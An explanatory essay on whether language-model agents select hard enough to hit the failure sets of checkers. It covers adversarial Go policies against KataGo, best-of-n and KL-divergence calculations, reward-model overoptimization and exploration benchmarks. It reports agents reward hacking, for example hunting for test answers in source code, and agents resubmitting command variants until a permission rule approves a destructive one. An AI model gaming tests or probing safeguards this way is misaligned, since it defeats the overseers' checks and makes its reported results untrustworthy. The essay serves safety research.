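# Do current language-model agents search hard enough to reach worst-case inputs?

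## What does it mean for an agent to reach a worst-case input?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and ordinary software carries it out. The model then receives the result as new text and proposes the next action. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) lists software engineering, web browsing and robot control among the settings where people now use such agents. A single job can take hundreds of actions, and often nobody reads them as they happen.

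Something therefore has to check the actions automatically. A test suite runs the agent's code and reports whether it passes, a scoring model gives an answer a number, and a permission rule allows or blocks a command. Each of these is a checker, meaning anything that receives an agent's actions or outputs and should accept only the good ones. Code or a command is an input to a checker, just as a photograph is an input to a face-recognition program. But the agent chooses the input, and it can often see the result and try again.

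The failure set of a checker, or of any other safeguard, is the set of all inputs on which it gives a badly wrong result. Suppose a permission rule lets a destructive command through about once per million requests from ordinary users. That rate is an average-case estimate, the probability of failure when inputs come from ordinary use. A worst-case guarantee is much stronger. It means that no permitted input causes a failure, no matter who or what chose it. Standard training does not provide such guarantees. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, developers typically train for average-case performance, which can leave the probability of rare and very harmful events largely uncontrolled.

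A worst-case input is a member of the failure set that ordinary use would almost never produce but that a search might find. Finding any member of the failure set is enough, so the term is slightly misleading in suggesting that an agent must find the single worst input. If the permission rule mishandles ten thousand different commands, an agent needs to find only one of them.

### A superhuman Go program that loses to a bad player

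The board game Go is an unusually clean example. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see the network's weights, and during games it could only make legal moves.

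The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how much the program looks ahead. At that setting KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet it plays Go poorly enough that human amateurs beat it.

The attacker steers KataGo into building a group of stones that loops round and connects to itself, then surrounds the loop and captures it. *Adversarial policies in Go*, Wang and colleagues' project page, describes one such game. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances passed 90% by move 9. Up to move 189, it could have saved the loop with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it did not make them. In another game, the estimate fell from 91% to under 1% between one KataGo turn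 and the next.

KataGo learned by playing against itself, and looped groups are rare in that kind of play, which may explain how such a large weakness survived so much training. *Go has been un-solved*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, plausibly suggests that a simple method of judging groups is right in more than 99.9% of cases, so training put little pressure on KataGo to learn a more complicated and more correct one. The writer was only about 70% confident of this and also put part of the blame on the type of neural network, which later experiments did not support. The scarcity of examples remains a good explanation. KataGo's judgement was excellent on average, but the adversary changed which positions came up and made a very rare one routine.

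Go also illustrates why reaching any member of the failure set is enough. KataGo's developer points out in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that there are enormously many kinds of looped positions, which vary in the size of the loop, the space inside it, the state of the neighbouring groups and so on. An adversary will probably find one or two of the flaws somewhat arbitrarily and then exploit those without discovering the rest.

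Defenders have tried several times to fix the weakness. Wang and colleagues' first adversary used a different trick, getting KataGo to end the game by passing too early. With a hard-coded rule against early passing, KataGo beat that adversary in all 1,000 test games, but a new round of training produced an adversary that used the loop. KataGo's developers then started a small share of its practice games from looped positions. The loop adversary won none of 50 games against one updated version, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further.

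Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more systematically: later KataGo versions trained more on looped positions, nine rounds in which a defender and an attacker took turns training against each other, and a new Go program built on a different type of network, a vision transformer. Newly trained adversaries beat all three. The table's figures for 2022 and May 2023 come from Wang and colleagues, and the others come from Tseng and colleagues.

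| Defence | Adversary's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 97% | 4,096 |
| Practice on looped positions, May 2023 version | 47% | 4,096 |
| Practice on looped positions, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice on looped positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

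The defences generally made attacks less reliable and increased the compute they needed. One adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, but their defences could not stop an attacker that kept adapting. One of their adversaries stopped using the loop and won 91% of its games at 512 visits by exploiting an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing.

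The Go result shows that a system with superb average performance can still have a failure set, and that a determined search can reach it. The analogy to language-model agents is limited, however, because Wang and colleagues used about 2,200 GPU-days (days of work by one specialised processor) to train an adversary against a single opponent, and an agent fixing a bug does nothing comparable. Whether today's agents search nearly that hard is a separate, empirical question.

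### Where the selection happens

An agent can reach a worst-case input without malice. An exploit is an action that scores well by using a flaw in the checker instead of doing the task, and reward hacking is scoring well through exploits. Intent is not part of either definition. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law* tells the story of a Soviet factory whose managers had to meet a target for the number of shoes, so the factory began making large numbers of tiny ones. The count had been a reasonable proxy for useful production until people started optimizing for it.

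A process with no intentions can have the same effect. FAR.AI, the research group behind much of the Go work, discusses this in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many plans for making AI safe use helper systems to train or check a main system, so the main system's outputs become the helper's inputs. If the helper supplies the training signal, training partly rewards the main system for exploiting the helper. The "adversary" may then simply be gradient descent, the routine that adjusts a model's weights in small steps to raise its score.

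Optimization pressure is how strongly a process favours high-scoring outputs over those it would produce without selection. It can enter at three points.

- **In training.** A model makes many attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely in future. Outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final result, works this way. An agent with this history may produce an exploit on its first try, with no visible search, because the search took place months earlier.
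- **Within one run.** The agent tries something, reads the error message and tries something else. An agent that meets a refusal and then submits variations of the same command is searching the permission rule's inputs, whether or not anything in its reasoning describes it that way.
- **In an outer loop.** A program around the model launches many attempts and keeps the one with the best score. The model may have no information that the other attempts exist.

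The outer loop, which is easy to overlook, can turn a mild agent into a strong search. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small, safety-trained models 313 undisguised harmful requests. When each model gave its single default answer, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

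The samples in that experiment were repeated draws from the same model, and none involved any effort to get around the safety training. If a checker happens to score the rare bad output above the common good ones, the loop will return the bad output. JafariRaviz and colleagues saw a more benign version of this when they split a fixed search budget among several independent copies of a model and kept the best result. They got better results, although they had proved that an ideal searcher would gain nothing from the split. The loop made up for exploration that the model did not do on its own.

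An assessment of how hard "the agent" searches has to cover the whole system, including the agent's training and any program that picks among its attempts.

### Two views of today's agents

One view combines the claim that current agents mostly settle for good-enough answers with the claim that their failures come from confusion. People often take evidence for one claim as evidence for the other.

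Satisficing means stopping at the first option that seems good enough. The idea comes from research on bounded rationality, the study of how people make decisions with limited time and information. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) applies it to steering language models. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz and colleagues) provides more direct evidence on whether models satisfice. In its experiments, models had a limited number of queries to find the best solution in a hidden environment and were explicitly told to maximise. They tended to commit early to a mediocre solution, and mostly did worse than search routines a few lines long.

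Confusion is failure through error, lost context or inconsistency that serves no score or goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split a model's error into a consistent share, from repeating the same mistake, and an inconsistent share, from doing different things on different attempts. The inconsistent share grew as models reasoned for longer and took more actions. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They point out that a language model is not an optimizer before reinforcement learning and has to learn to act like one.

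An agent can fit either description without the other. An orderly agent satisfices when it writes the obvious fix, sees the tests pass and stops. A muddled agent might search a lot, submitting four hundred versions of a command because it has lost track of the ones it already tried. Satisficing also does not rule out exploits. If the agent's standard is a passing test and it cannot find an honest solution, the first option that meets the standard may well be an exploit.

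The opposing view starts from cases in which agents searched persistently for shortcuts. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects many of them. When developers close one route to a test's answers, agents often look for another, moving from web searches to the test's source code and then to copies on other sites. Training can strengthen this habit because successful cheating raises the score. Rogero picked these cases because they involve cheating, so they cannot show how common it is, and Rogero reports mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often.

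*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) reports systematic failures that resemble runaway optimization in language models given simple tasks with long horizons. This challenges the common assumption that language models are safer than older reinforcement-learning agents because they predict text and do not persistently optimize anything.

The two views are less opposed than they look. Hägele and colleagues themselves conclude that their results make research on reward hacking relatively more important. The same model could also settle for an easy answer on one task, lose track of a second and search for exploits on a third. The disagreement is about how often each behaviour occurs and under what conditions.

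### Whether a measured failure rate still holds

The permission rule has a one-in-a-million failure rate. If an agent does ordinary work in an ordinary way and sends the rule 1,000 requests a day, it should get a wrong approval about once every three years. That rate may still be too high for a large deployment. Angell and colleagues note that a million queries a day would produce an average of one failure daily. But the rate still predicts how often failures will occur, so a company can plan for them.

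Confusion makes the number less reliable. An agent that has lost track of which folder it is in will send commands that ordinary users rarely send, and the rule may do much worse on those. Hilton (2025) says in *Low probability estimation* that the main reason to care about very rare failures is that they can become far more likely when the mix of inputs changes. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. But confused agents are not trying to trigger the rule's mistakes, so the company can sample the commands they send and measure again.

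Measuring again helps little when an agent searches for exploits. The agent tries another variation after each refusal and stops when one is approved, so the destructive commands that get through are exactly the ones the rule mishandles. Fixing those can prompt a search for others, as KataGo's developers discovered. The company then needs either a worst-case guarantee or a way to limit the search. Guarantees are hard to get, and in 2023 FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that the robustness problem would be solved before transformative AI arrives and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. Requiring guarantees for every checker would be enormously expensive, and would waste money if agents seldom search hard enough to make them necessary.

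## How much selection does it take to turn a rare failure into a likely one?

We can partly calculate whether agents search hard enough to make guarantees necessary. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one ordinary output in a million and scores those bad outputs above all good ones. The assumption about scores is pessimistic, but this is the case to worry about, because selecting by score would filter out bad outputs that scored poorly.

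### Keeping the best of many attempts

The simplest kind of selection is best-of-n sampling, in which an outer loop draws n outputs independently and keeps the one with the highest score. If p is the probability that a single output is a failure, the probability that none of the n outputs is a failure is (1 − p)^n. Since failures outscore everything else, the loop returns a failure whenever it draws at least one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

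| Attempts (n) | Chance that the selected output is a failure | Divergence from ordinary output, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0 nats |
| 100 | 0.01% | 3.6 nats |
| 10,000 | 1% | 8.2 nats |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 10.5 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 12.8 nats |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 13.9 nats |

If each attempt independently has probability p of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is roughly n × p while n is far below 1/p, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles the risk. When p is one in a million, the chance passes 50% at about 693,000 attempts.

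The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of optimization pressure. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability after selection to its ordinary probability, averaged over the outputs that selection produces. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n.

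The formula follows from ranking outputs by score. Let u be the fraction of ordinary outputs that a given output beats. Best-of-n makes that output n × u^(n−1) times as likely, and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives ln n − (n − 1)/n. Tied scores can only lower the result, so the column gives upper limits.

Divergence grows very slowly with the number of attempts. Going from 100 attempts to a million multiplies the chance of failure by about 6,300, but raises the divergence only from 3.6 nats to 12.8. A few nats can therefore separate a negligible risk from a likely failure.

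### When an average-case estimate survives selection

Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, designed a type of agent, the "quantilizer", around a similar limit. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. It never picks an action below the cutoff, and each action above it becomes 1/q times as likely.

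For any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm can therefore rise by a factor of at most 1/q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's work, gives the examples that choosing from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times. With the one-in-a-million checker, choosing from the top 1% gives at most a 0.01% chance of failure, about the same as best-of-100.

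If selection raises the probability of any single output by at most a factor of t, the chance of failure after selection is at most t × p, where p is the chance before selection. A company that can tolerate one failure in 10,000 can therefore keep relying on its one-in-a-million estimate as long as t is no more than 100, even if it doesn't know which outputs are failures. According to *when to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post about Taylor's proofs, quantilizing also gets the highest expected score of any method that respects a given t.

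A pass/fail test suite fits this scheme well. An agent that draws ordinary outputs until one passes is in effect choosing at random from all the outputs that would pass. If 10% of ordinary outputs are honest successes, then q is about 10%, and only one accepted output in 100,000 is a failure. If honest successes are as rare as failures, at one in a million, half of the accepted outputs are failures. If the agent cannot do the task honestly at all, every accepted output is a failure, although finding one takes about a million attempts. So even a satisficing agent can select strongly for outputs that wrongly pass when the task is too hard for it.

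Taylor's bound depends heavily on the choice of ordinary distribution, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Part of the problem is that the factors multiply with each choice. Six choices in a row, each from the top 10%, can make a particular sequence of six actions a million times as likely. A failure that requires an unusual combination of steps could therefore go from one in a million to nearly certain without any single choice looking extreme.

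### What one nat permits

Developers seldom limit t. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they commonly penalise the average divergence instead. RLHF trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then trains a language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The penalty helps by discouraging the language model from drifting too far from where it started, but a small average divergence does not guarantee that rare failures stay rare.

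Suppose the penalty holds the divergence to one nat. The cheapest way to raise the probability of failure from p to some larger value a is to leave all other outputs in their old proportions. The divergence is then

a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

With p at one in a million and a at 9.5%, the first term is about 1.09 and the second about −0.09, which adds up to one nat. **A budget of one nat therefore permits a 9.5% probability of an event that used to happen once in a million.**

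Best-of-n needs 100,000 attempts and up to 10.5 nats to reach the same 9.5%, because it also pushes all the other outputs towards higher scores. With six attempts, it stays just under one nat and has a failure chance of only six in a million. The one-nat example has nearly the same divergence but produces about 16,000 times as many failures. This is possible because divergence averages the logarithm of the factor by which each output's probability changes. Failures in the one-nat example become 95,000 times as likely, but only the logarithm of that factor enters the average, and only for the 9.5% of outputs that are failures.

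The calculation shows what the divergence budget allows, but training may not use the budget this way. Still, this concentrated pattern is plausible. If all honest outputs score about the same and failures score well above them, the best policy under a divergence penalty shifts probability onto the failures and leaves the honest outputs in the same proportions to one another. Gao and colleagues similarly warn that very small, well-targeted changes to a model could substantially alter its behaviour within a small divergence budget.

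### When the checker's errors have heavy tails

In the running example, the bad outputs have a fixed top score. Some scoring models have no upper limit on scores, so the size of their errors matters too. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as true value plus an error and ask whether a divergence penalty keeps optimization useful. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target.

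For Kwa and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above some level falls more slowly than any exponential as the level rises. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. Raising their probability to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average score and requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats from the original model. Errors above a million occur once in 10^18 outputs, but raising their probability to only one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. The divergence needed for the same gain approaches zero as the errors become more extreme. Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can in this way reach an arbitrarily high average score, with almost no divergence, while being no more useful than before.

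With normally distributed errors, by contrast, adding 10 points to the average through error alone would take at least 50 nats if the errors' standard deviation is one point. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the model more and more useful. Kwa and colleagues show why independence matters with an example in which the errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only for mediocre outputs. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so hard selection gains nothing.

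El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tail of the distribution determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak form of the law, where over-optimizing is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a similar classification without assuming independence, which is welcome because so much depends on that assumption.

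The evidence on real reward models is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, and their scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points. The researchers acknowledge that a stronger search might have found something worse.

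Capping the score rules out this kind of catastrophe, and a pass/fail test suite has a capped score by design. But the cap doesn't limit how much damage an action can do. A command that deletes a database may get the same passing score as a correct bug fix, and the one-nat calculation still applies to it.

### Why optimizing a reward model helps and then hurts

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of how selection affects quality. They wanted to know how far they could optimize against a reward model before the answers got worse. Collecting enough human ratings would have been very expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked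 the gold score.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept improving. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, the researchers fitted these curves:

- **Best-of-n:** gold score = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how much optimizing helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's flaws erode that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and the entire gain is gone at four times the divergence reached there. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then found that it held up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for a comparable improvement, so the same number of nats does not mean the same amount of optimization in both methods.

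Later work has mostly extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, so removing that model does not prevent overoptimization.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of training data matters, which the 2022 experiments had left unclear. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, they found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits almost as well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for the square root of the logarithm), but growth in direct proportion to the data fits badly (0.571). Their theory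 implies that the useful divergence budget also grows only with the logarithm of the data. Beyond that budget, more optimization risks selecting for the proxy's errors.

All these experiments measure average quality, which might not visibly drop until well after a one-in-a-million failure has become common. They are more useful for understanding why a checker goes wrong under selection pressure. If the proxy's error were only independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising by a fixed share of every increase in the proxy score. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this mild effect "regressional". It can't explain the decline in the gold score, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to what Manheim and Garrabrant call the "extremal" case.

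In the extremal case, selection pushes outputs into a region where the usual relationship between score and value no longer holds. The checker may have learned a rule that was only approximately right. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, which is true over the usual range of lengths but not for a 40-page answer. The relationship can also fail because the world or the measuring instrument behaves differently outside the usual range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that typical outputs avoid this problem, and that optimizing too hard means leaving the typical range.

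In the adversarial case, a second agent has its own goals and takes the selection rule into account. For example, a buyer might rank products by review score, which reflects quality plus some error. A seller who understands the ranking can arrange for the products with the highest profit margins to have reviews that overstate their quality. Even if margin and review score are unrelated across all products, they are correlated among the top-ranked ones, so the buyer's selection serves the seller. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, even weak selection by the second agent can redirect the first agent's choice in this way.

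The Go adversary used its access to KataGo's network to find positions far outside KataGo's usual experience. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and cautioned that their fitted curves may not hold for models that can. The curves are therefore a poor guide to what a current agent would do to a checker.

### Estimating the tail from a small sample

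So far we have assumed that p is known, but measuring it takes many trials when failures are rare. At a true rate of one in a million, a tester needs 3 million random trials for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate the tail with far fewer queries.

The researchers first replace a yes-or-no result with a probability. A model that almost always refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in 10,000 attempts. They call this rate the query's elicitation probability. They can sometimes calculate it directly from the model's probabilities for a particular harmful answer, without waiting for that answer to appear. They then look at how the largest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries.

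The researchers calculate a score for each query, −ln(−ln P), where P is the elicitation probability. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score should form a straight line when plotted against that score. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

As an invented example, suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the top query in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, every further tenfold increase in queries shrinks it by another third. The forecast probability is then about 0.2% for the top query in 10,000, 1.7% for the top query in 100,000 and 6.5% for the top query in a million. A test of 1,000 queries could thus reveal the risk of a serious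 problem at larger scale, even if nothing bad happened during the test.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the risk from the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their tests on misuse. The forecasts underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The largest deployments in the study were about a thousand times the size of the test set, so using the method for billions of queries would mean extrapolating further than anyone has checked.

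The method also assumes that test queries and deployment queries are independent draws from the same source. This can hold for blind repetition, such as an outer loop that submits 100,000 random variations, but not for an agent that learns from each refusal. The ten highest scores in the original sample may be uninformative about the queries such an agent ends up sending. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study adaptive adversaries or shifts in the kind of query.

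Instead of forecasting from random queries, testers can search for failures deliberately. Jones and colleagues note that this can turn up failures too rare to matter in practice, and that testers can miss others by looking in the wrong place. The forecast is probably the better guide to ordinary use, while deliberate search probably gives a better idea of what an agent under pressure might find.

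### What a count of bits leaves out

The nats and bits in these calculations are measured relative to a starting distribution, which is different for a model that has already learned a type of flaw. Suppose training has taught a model to look for answers left in a test's files, and it now tries this on one attempt in 20. Best-of-20 then returns the exploit 64% of the time, assuming again that the exploit gets the top score. A million attempts gave about the same chance at the original rate, but this takes at most 2 nats of selection instead of 12.8.

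The search still took place, but during training, as it did for the Go adversary. What a language model learns from that search may also carry over to new tasks. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training on apparently harmless shortcuts can teach a general strategy of treating the evaluator as a target to game, separate from the task.

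Information that an agent finds during a run can also replace search. Picking out one possibility in a million takes about 20 bits, the information in a six-digit number. If a file the agent happens to open contains the right hint, the agent may need only one attempt.

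## How hard do language models search when told to maximise?

An agent with a large search budget may still search poorly. It may keep trying variations of one idea, or settle on the first decent result and use the rest of its budget to polish it. JafariRaviz and colleagues designed three problems to expose these failures, each with a mediocre solution that was easy to find and a much better one that took some exploring.

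### Three small search problems

In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve. It submits a number between 0 and 10 and receives the curve's height there. The main test curve has seven low hills, each at most 5 units high, and one peak that is 20 units high but only about 0.17 wide at half its height. A model that stays on the tallest of the low hills earns about a quarter of the maximum score.

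TreeSearch hides values in a branching network of 772 points, and the model can query only points next to ones it already knows. Six branches lead away from the start, and each soon divides into five similar paths. Three of the branches are traps, which start at 2, climb for a few steps and then almost level off, ending at about 16. The good branches start at 1 but gain 4 with every step and end at 45. The model is told that neighbouring values never differ by more than 4, so no branch can climb faster than the good ones. A careful searcher could look two points into every branch and then follow a good one to its end in a total of 22 queries.

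In MaxSatSearch, the model sets 15 true-or-false variables and learns how many of 120 hidden clauses, or conditions, the setting satisfies. Eighty of these are copies of one clause that requires four particular variables to have the right values. No other clause involves those four variables, so the model gets no hint until all four are right. A random setting has a 1 in 16 chance of having all four right, so 36 random settings would include a correct one about 90% of the time.

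The models had 36 to 60 queries, depending on the task. For comparison, the researchers wrote search routines a few lines long. HillSearch uses 80% of its queries on points spread across the interval and the rest on points near the best one so far. TreeSearch picks its next point at random but favours points that follow a high value. MaxSatSearch tries random settings for half its queries, then changes one variable at a time in the best setting it has found.

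The table gives average scores as a share of the maximum.

| Task | Queries | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Simple routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HillSearch | 36 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| HillSearch | 48 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| TreeSearch | 36 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| TreeSearch | 48 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| TreeSearch | 60 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| MaxSatSearch | 36 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
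| MaxSatSearch | 48 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

All the models scored below the simple routines here, and stronger models did not reliably do better. With 36 queries on the tree, GPT-5 scored 0.58, well below Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker model. The even smaller Qwen3-4B had the best tree score of any model, 0.95 with 60 queries, which almost matched the routine.

The HillSearch averages probably combine runs that found the narrow peak with runs that got stuck on a low hill. GPT-5's 0.72 with 48 queries suggests that it found the peak in roughly two-thirds of its runs. Results also depend heavily on the curve. On a second curve, GPT-5 scored only 0.41 with 36 queries, while the routine scored 0.88. JafariRaviz and colleagues repeated the comparison on 50 random instances of each task, but only with Qwen2.5-7B, which again generally did worse than the routines.

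GPT-5 ran with its reasoning effort set to "minimal", so these scores may understate what it can do. But more reasoning might not raise them. With 36 queries, raising GPT-5-mini's effort to medium lowered its score from 0.85 to 0.61 in HillSearch and from 0.67 to 0.53 in TreeSearch.

### How the models spent their queries

The detailed traces come mostly from Qwen2.5-7B, so they may not describe larger models well. In one failed HillSearch run of 48 queries, the model explored for about six queries and spent the other 42 near low hills. On the tree, it usually followed whichever branch it had entered to the end, even after the values had nearly stopped rising. In MaxSatSearch, it often changed one variable at a time, which is a poor way to find a clause that needs four correct values at once. In some runs, it found a high-scoring setting and then submitted it repeatedly.

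The repeated submissions are satisficing in the strict sense, because the model stopped looking even though it had queries left and had been told to maximise. The other behaviours could equally come from a model that is trying to find something better but is bad at searching.

Extra queries helped the models less than they helped the routines. Qwen2.5-7B's tree score went from 0.71 to 0.72 when its budget rose from 36 queries to 60. JafariRaviz and colleagues use a simple model to explain why splitting the budget among independent copies worked better. In it, the chance of success is c × x^α, where x is the share of the full budget and α is below 1, so that later queries add less than earlier ones. Take c = 0.3 and α = 0.5:

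- One run with the whole budget succeeds 30% of the time.
- Two runs with half the budget each succeed 21% of the time, and at least one of them succeeds 38% of the time.
- Four runs with a quarter each succeed 15% of the time, and at least one succeeds 48% of the time.

Splitting stops helping once the success rate is high enough, because the copies then mostly duplicate one another's successes.

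The length of a good branch also helps explain the tree scores. A good branch is 12 points long, so a model that follows one branch without trying others needs 12 queries to reach the best value. When the researchers split 36 queries into three threads of 12, GPT-5's score rose from 0.58 to 0.93. Three branches picked at random will include at least one good one seven times out of eight. Four threads of nine scored only 0.65, probably because nine steps down a good branch reach a value of 33 out of 45. So the threads probably helped by restarting the model before it could spend another 24 queries on a trap, and not by making it explore better.

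Periodically replacing the transcript with a summary helped too. Six summaries raised Qwen2.5-7B's HillSearch score from 0.33 to 0.62. However, each summary listed the unexplored gaps in the interval and included a prompt for the model to consider whether it was stuck, so the model had less exploring to do on its own.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a fresh start might help. The researchers tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on choosing experiments from seven chemistry, biology and materials datasets. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, but they chose experiments close to those already listed in the prompt. Explicitly telling them to explore made no difference. The researchers then removed the list of past results and let the models learn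 from them only through a statistical tool. The models' choices became about as exploratory as those of a standard statistical method, but their scores did not reliably improve.

Akke and colleagues call this a competence gap rather than a preference for safe choices. If they are right, "satisficing" is a misleading name for much of what these experiments measured. Anyone who relies on an agent stopping at a good-enough result would then be relying on a weakness that better tools or training could remove.

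### Committing early and giving up late

Early commitment also appears in a much simpler setting. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to pass each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two peers. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the agent could see a running record of both. Over 30 runs per model, GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and stay with it. A standard method that gives a bonus to less-tested options mostly chose the better peer.

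An agent that makes the mistake of using the worse peer throughout gets only about five fewer answers right in 50, and the peers are hard to tell apart. Even after 25 questions each, the better one would be ahead only a little over 70% of the time. More worryingly, the agents rarely went back to check. In their larger experiments, Choi and colleagues found that prompting agents to balance exploration and exploitation often did worse than choosing peers at random.

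Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *BAGEN* that models keep expecting to succeed until late in runs that fail, although these results might suggest that they give up easily. They recorded complete runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on puzzles, web research, software repair and warehouse management. They then replayed each run to the same model step by step, asking it to estimate how much more budget it would need or to declare the task impossible. In failed runs, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions of success dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

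The models could predict, to some extent, whether they would succeed. Stopping each run the first time the model called its task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The predictions came from replays, so we can't tell from them why the original runs continued.

An agent can therefore be persistent and still explore very little. Persistence is dangerous for a checker when a task has no honest solution, but an agent that keeps trying minor variations of one idea will cover much less of the checker's failure set than you would expect from its number of attempts.

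### Newer models, and models that can write code

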